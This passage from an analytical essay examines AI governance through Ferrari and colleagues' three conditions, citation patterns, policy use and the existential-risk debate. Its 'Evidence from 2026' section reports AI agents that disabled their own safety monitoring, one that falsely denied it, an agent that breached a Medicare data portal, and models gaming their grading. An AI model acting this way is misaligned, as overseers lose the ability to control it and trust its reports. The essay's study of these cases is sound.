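The averages are an imperfect measure of how disclosure changed. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies for reports, which prompted the companies to publish new information. For 2025 the researchers revised the indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which may explain some of the fall. But some of the fall reflects a real decline in disclosure. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14.

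Scores also varied widely around the 2025 average. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78, while the other ten companies averaged about 30. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released open models and also averaged 30, so publishing weights did not ensure a high score.

Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. Twenty indicators deal with data, including disclosure of the five largest sources of each kind, such as licensed or synthetic data. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model, although OpenAI had reported such an overlap for GPT-3.

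Companies that signed the Code of Practice scored slightly higher than the rest, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. This is weak evidence that the Code works, since more open companies may have been more willing to sign. The researchers finalised the scores before October 2025, within two months of the Act's first duties for model developers taking effect, so the 2025 edition can't show what the law has changed.

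Disclosure scores have other limits. Companies can raise their scores through effort, and those that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. A company can also earn points by openly describing a bad practice, and a high score doesn't mean that anyone could force it to change a model. The Index leaves out what regulators learn in private, so OpenAI could give the Commission complete documentation of GPT-6 Astra without gaining any points.

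## Reception, policy use and the dispute over existential risk

### Citations and parallel work

By May 2026, two and a half years after *Observe, inspect, modify* went online, Crossref counted 27 works that cite it. Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, can count a citation only if the publisher registers the citing work and supplies its reference list, so the total misses most government reports and many books. Crossref also counts a passing mention the same as a work that builds on the three conditions.

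The citation "Ferrari et al., 2023" is also ambiguous, because Ferrari, van Dijck and van den Bosch published two pieces together that year. It may refer to their earlier comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Ferrari's 2025 chapter adopts all three conditions, but that is little evidence that the conditions influenced other people.

Two later works on democratic control of AI do not cite the article, though one might expect them to. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue that the public should be able to challenge AI companies' decisions, and propose three conditions of their own for this: ways to organise, a separation of powers, and alternative and independent sources of information.

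Only the last of these resembles anything on Ferrari's list. The other two fill a gap, because Ferrari describes what an overseer must be able to do to a system but not how the public could make a reluctant overseer act. A novelist who finds her books in a training set may not be able to afford a lawsuit, but an association of novelists might. Companies do consult the public. Anthropic, for example, recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its Claude models. Cohen and Suzor object that in such exercises the company still chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers.

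In the second work, a Council of Europe study titled *Generative AI and Democracy*, Helberger, de Vreese and colleagues (2026) call the lack of "transparency and observability" a major obstacle to democratic accountability. The wording resembles Ferrari's, but this isn't evidence of influence, because Rieder and Hofmann were already using "observability" in 2020. One of the study's co-authors, Agustin Ferrari Braun, is a different person from Ferrari.

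*Relevance of the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention*, an expert opinion that Helberger (2024) wrote for Switzerland's Federal Media Commission, cites another article Ferrari co-wrote, "Big AI", which is about cloud infrastructure. Helberger also argues that the AI Act assigns procedures and responsibilities but leaves a "substantive vacuum", because it doesn't settle when an AI system endangers fundamental rights. This criticism applies to the three conditions too. An inspector with access to a chatbot's model and the power to order changes might find that it describes one political party's policies more warmly than another's, but would still need a standard for how much bias is too much.

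*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) calls generative AI a poor regulatory target because the same system can serve so many purposes and people can adapt it so easily. It advises policymakers to look for better targets and to use constraints elsewhere in the supply chain. Ferrari's separation of applications from models partly answers this objection, since a regulator can deal with a harmful use at the level of the application. But the objection still counts against the chapter's focus on the foundation model.

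*Prompt Governance?* (2026) raises a problem for the third condition, modifiability. Developers steer chatbots partly through system-level instructions, which are written in ordinary language and apply across conversations. These instructions do not reliably control what the model does, although they look ideal to regulate because people can easily read and change them. The paper warns of a "false sense of control". A government could order a company to add a sentence forbidding medical advice and confirm that it was added, but the chatbot might still recommend doses. Being able to modify a system is therefore of little use unless someone also checks that the change worked.

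### The Dutch briefing

The authors made their clearest contribution to policy before the article came out. In September 2023 they briefed the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy, while several ministries were preparing a joint "vision for generative AI". According to Utrecht University's *UU researchers advise government on regulation of ChatGPT and other generative AI*, they based their advice on the *Nature Machine Intelligence* comment.

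They told the ministry that governance depends on precise definitions and "clearly specified transparency obligations". Lawmakers working on the AI Act had not yet said which technical details companies must make accessible, or to whom. The authors wanted independent researchers to have access to defined layers of information to test the models. They also called for investment in open and public alternatives such as BLOOM, and warned that these would need continued state support to compete with the computing power of large technology companies.

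Most of public inspectability is already present, but modifiability is missing, at least in the university's account, which mentions no power to make a company change a model. The word "transparency" also still appears. Three months later, Ferrari finished a chapter that rejects it.

No policy document citing the article itself has turned up so far. If the authors' ideas reached the Dutch government, they more likely did so through the briefing.

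### From oversight to ownership

Ferrari's other work focused on the industry, although renaming the first condition from "industrial" to "analytical" observability had looked like a step away from it. In *The age of digital democracy*, an essay written for the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS) around the same time as the chapter, Ferrari calls warnings about AI-powered misinformation "overblown" and argues that they distract from the few companies that dominate the industry. Ferrari proposes turning AI infrastructure into a public utility like water or electricity.

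So Ferrari did not abandon the idea of a utility that is missing from the three conditions. It moved from the models, where the *Nature Machine Intelligence* comment had placed it, to the hardware underneath. Ferrari gives three reasons:

- **Cost:** data centres are so expensive, and the established providers so far ahead, that European firms cannot compete on equal terms. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, shows how entrenched those providers are.
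- **Influence over others:** whoever runs the infrastructure can set terms for the businesses that depend on it, including labour standards and respect for human rights.
- **Public investment:** states helped to pay for the research, data and computing power behind systems like ChatGPT, but companies keep the returns.

Ferrari accepts that the comparison with water and electricity is inexact. A utility would not remove the need for the three conditions, because a company could rent a publicly owned data centre and use it to train a model that nobody else may examine.

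Ferrari's 2026 lecture slides, *The Governance of Transformers*, list about 25,000 graphics processors for the EU's 15 "AI factories" (public-private computing centres) and more than a million each for Meta and OpenAI. The slides also give the EU four roles: regulator, buyer, producer and facilitator of investment. The three conditions concern only its role as regulator.

The EU could have more influence as a buyer or funder. Ferrari notes that research funders already refuse money to projects that don't meet their data-sharing standards, and asks whether public spending on AI should carry similar conditions. Such conditions could help with the layers that developers can change only before training, because a government that pays for the computing power can set its terms then, whereas an inspector usually arrives after the model is finished. Ferrari adds that the EU has no benchmark for judging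 whether its AI investments benefit society, which is similar to the article's criticism that oversight lacks benchmarks.

Ferrari now studies "digital leverage", according to the Weizenbaum Institute's profile *Dr. Fabian Ferrari*. A company or state has this leverage when it controls a step in making AI that others cannot bypass, so they have to come to terms with it. Ferrari contrasts the study of how companies and states create such dependence with "digital sovereignty", which is about repairing dependence once it exists.

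The idea exposes a weakness in the third condition. Whether a system is modifiable depends partly on how much the regulator and the company need each other. The European Commission has the legal power to withdraw a model from the market, but if hospitals and ministries across Europe rely on that model, using the power would hurt the EU as well as the company.

### Mysterious forces and negotiable objects

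The abstract contrasts negotiable objects with mysterious forces. Ferrari's chapter adds the charge that talk of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) serves corporate lobbying. The reasoning is presumably that a company seems indispensable if it says only experts could control its product, and that lawmakers who worry about extinction spend less time on whose books the company used for training. The FEPS essay treats fears of misinformation in much the same way.

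Companies may well profit from such talk, but a claim that helps a lobbyist can still be true. The contrast is also weaker than it looks, because an object can be both negotiable and dangerous. Governments regulate chemicals, Fisher's example of a regulatory object, because some of them are poisonous.

The abstract of Ferrari's chapter, *The Governance of Generative AI*, contrasts regulatory objects with "inevitable forces" and does not mention existential risk. The book's *Introduction*, by van Dijck and colleagues (2025), likewise denies that generative AI and the metaverse are "inevitable forces of nature". Inevitability is a better target for criticism than existential risk, because people who fear a catastrophe can reject it too. Anyone who campaigns for tighter control of AI must believe that control is possible.

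The two camps also want many of the same things. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, concern about increasingly capable models has led to a focus on better testing, safeguards on model inputs and outputs, and limits on access to weights. Testing and safeguards fit Ferrari's second and third conditions well. The AI Act also shows the overlap, since it lets the Commission require measures to reduce a model's systemic risks. Without the fear of large-scale harm, the Act would probably fall further short of the third condition.

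Ferrari and colleagues disagree with people worried about catastrophic risk over access to model weights. Their example of openness is BLOOM, but the other side thinks it would be a mistake to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because it cannot be recalled once people have downloaded it. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, since Ferrari and colleagues concede that openness is not enough without safeguards.

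### Evidence from 2026

In 2023, fears of losing control over AI rested mostly on theory. Since then, companies have released agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and some have misbehaved. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 such cases involving its own agents, as Fortune (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*.

An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The government did not learn of it until September, and the prime minister called the direct effects minor, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI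 said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

In November Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of a high risk that AI will take over within three years. The reasoning, according to *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...* (Forbes Australia, 2026), is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. This is a forecast, and the incidents at OpenAI fall far short of a takeover. But both concern how real systems behave, and a company gains little from announcing that its agents switch off its own safeguards, so it's hard to dismiss either as lobbying.

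This behaviour also makes inspection harder, because a model that has learned to game its training might also game a regulator's test. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that regulators can identify a single breach by an agent but learn little from it about whether that service, or a similar one, will repeat it. It adds that training by reward may encourage agents to get around monitoring. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) casts doubt on proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, because inspectors cannot verify a model's capabilities as reliably as they can check physical objects.

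The systems are mysterious in the limited sense that an inspector could have access to all five of Ferrari's layers and still not know what an agent will do next week. The comparison with chemicals fails here because a chemical behaves the same way whether or not anyone is observing it.

### How the authors could reply

Ferrari, van Dijck and van den Bosch could answer that the incidents support their argument. OpenAI built the agents, decided what they could reach, and chose when to tell the public. Calling an agent "rogue" draws attention away from those decisions, whereas treating it as an object keeps the responsibility with the company. Australia's three-month wait is the kind of failure that observability and public inspectability should prevent. People who think a catastrophe is likely can also accept the three conditions, because the more dangerous a system is, the less sense it makes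 to let its maker supervise it.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* supports this reply. It finds that inspection tools only partly protect people when the institution behind them lacks the authority to act, which is close to Ferrari's claim that the conditions depend on one another. Its example is Inspect, the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute. The software survived when the government renamed the institute and narrowed its mandate, but it can't compel a company to do anything.

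The paper also notes that AI companies enforce their own safety policies without an outside check. It recommends borrowing from the US Food and Drug Administration, which lets makers of medical devices specify in advance the changes they may make later. For AI, any change outside the agreed range would involve the regulator. That would give the third condition a workable procedure that people on both sides of the dispute could support.

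If, as this reply holds, the conditions matter most for the most dangerous systems, Ferrari, van Dijck and van den Bosch can't also treat the fear of catastrophe as a distraction from governing those systems. They would also need to say what a regulator should do when inspection cannot show how an agent will behave. People worried about catastrophe would keep the system off the market until someone can show that it is safe. The three conditions allow this but don't require it.
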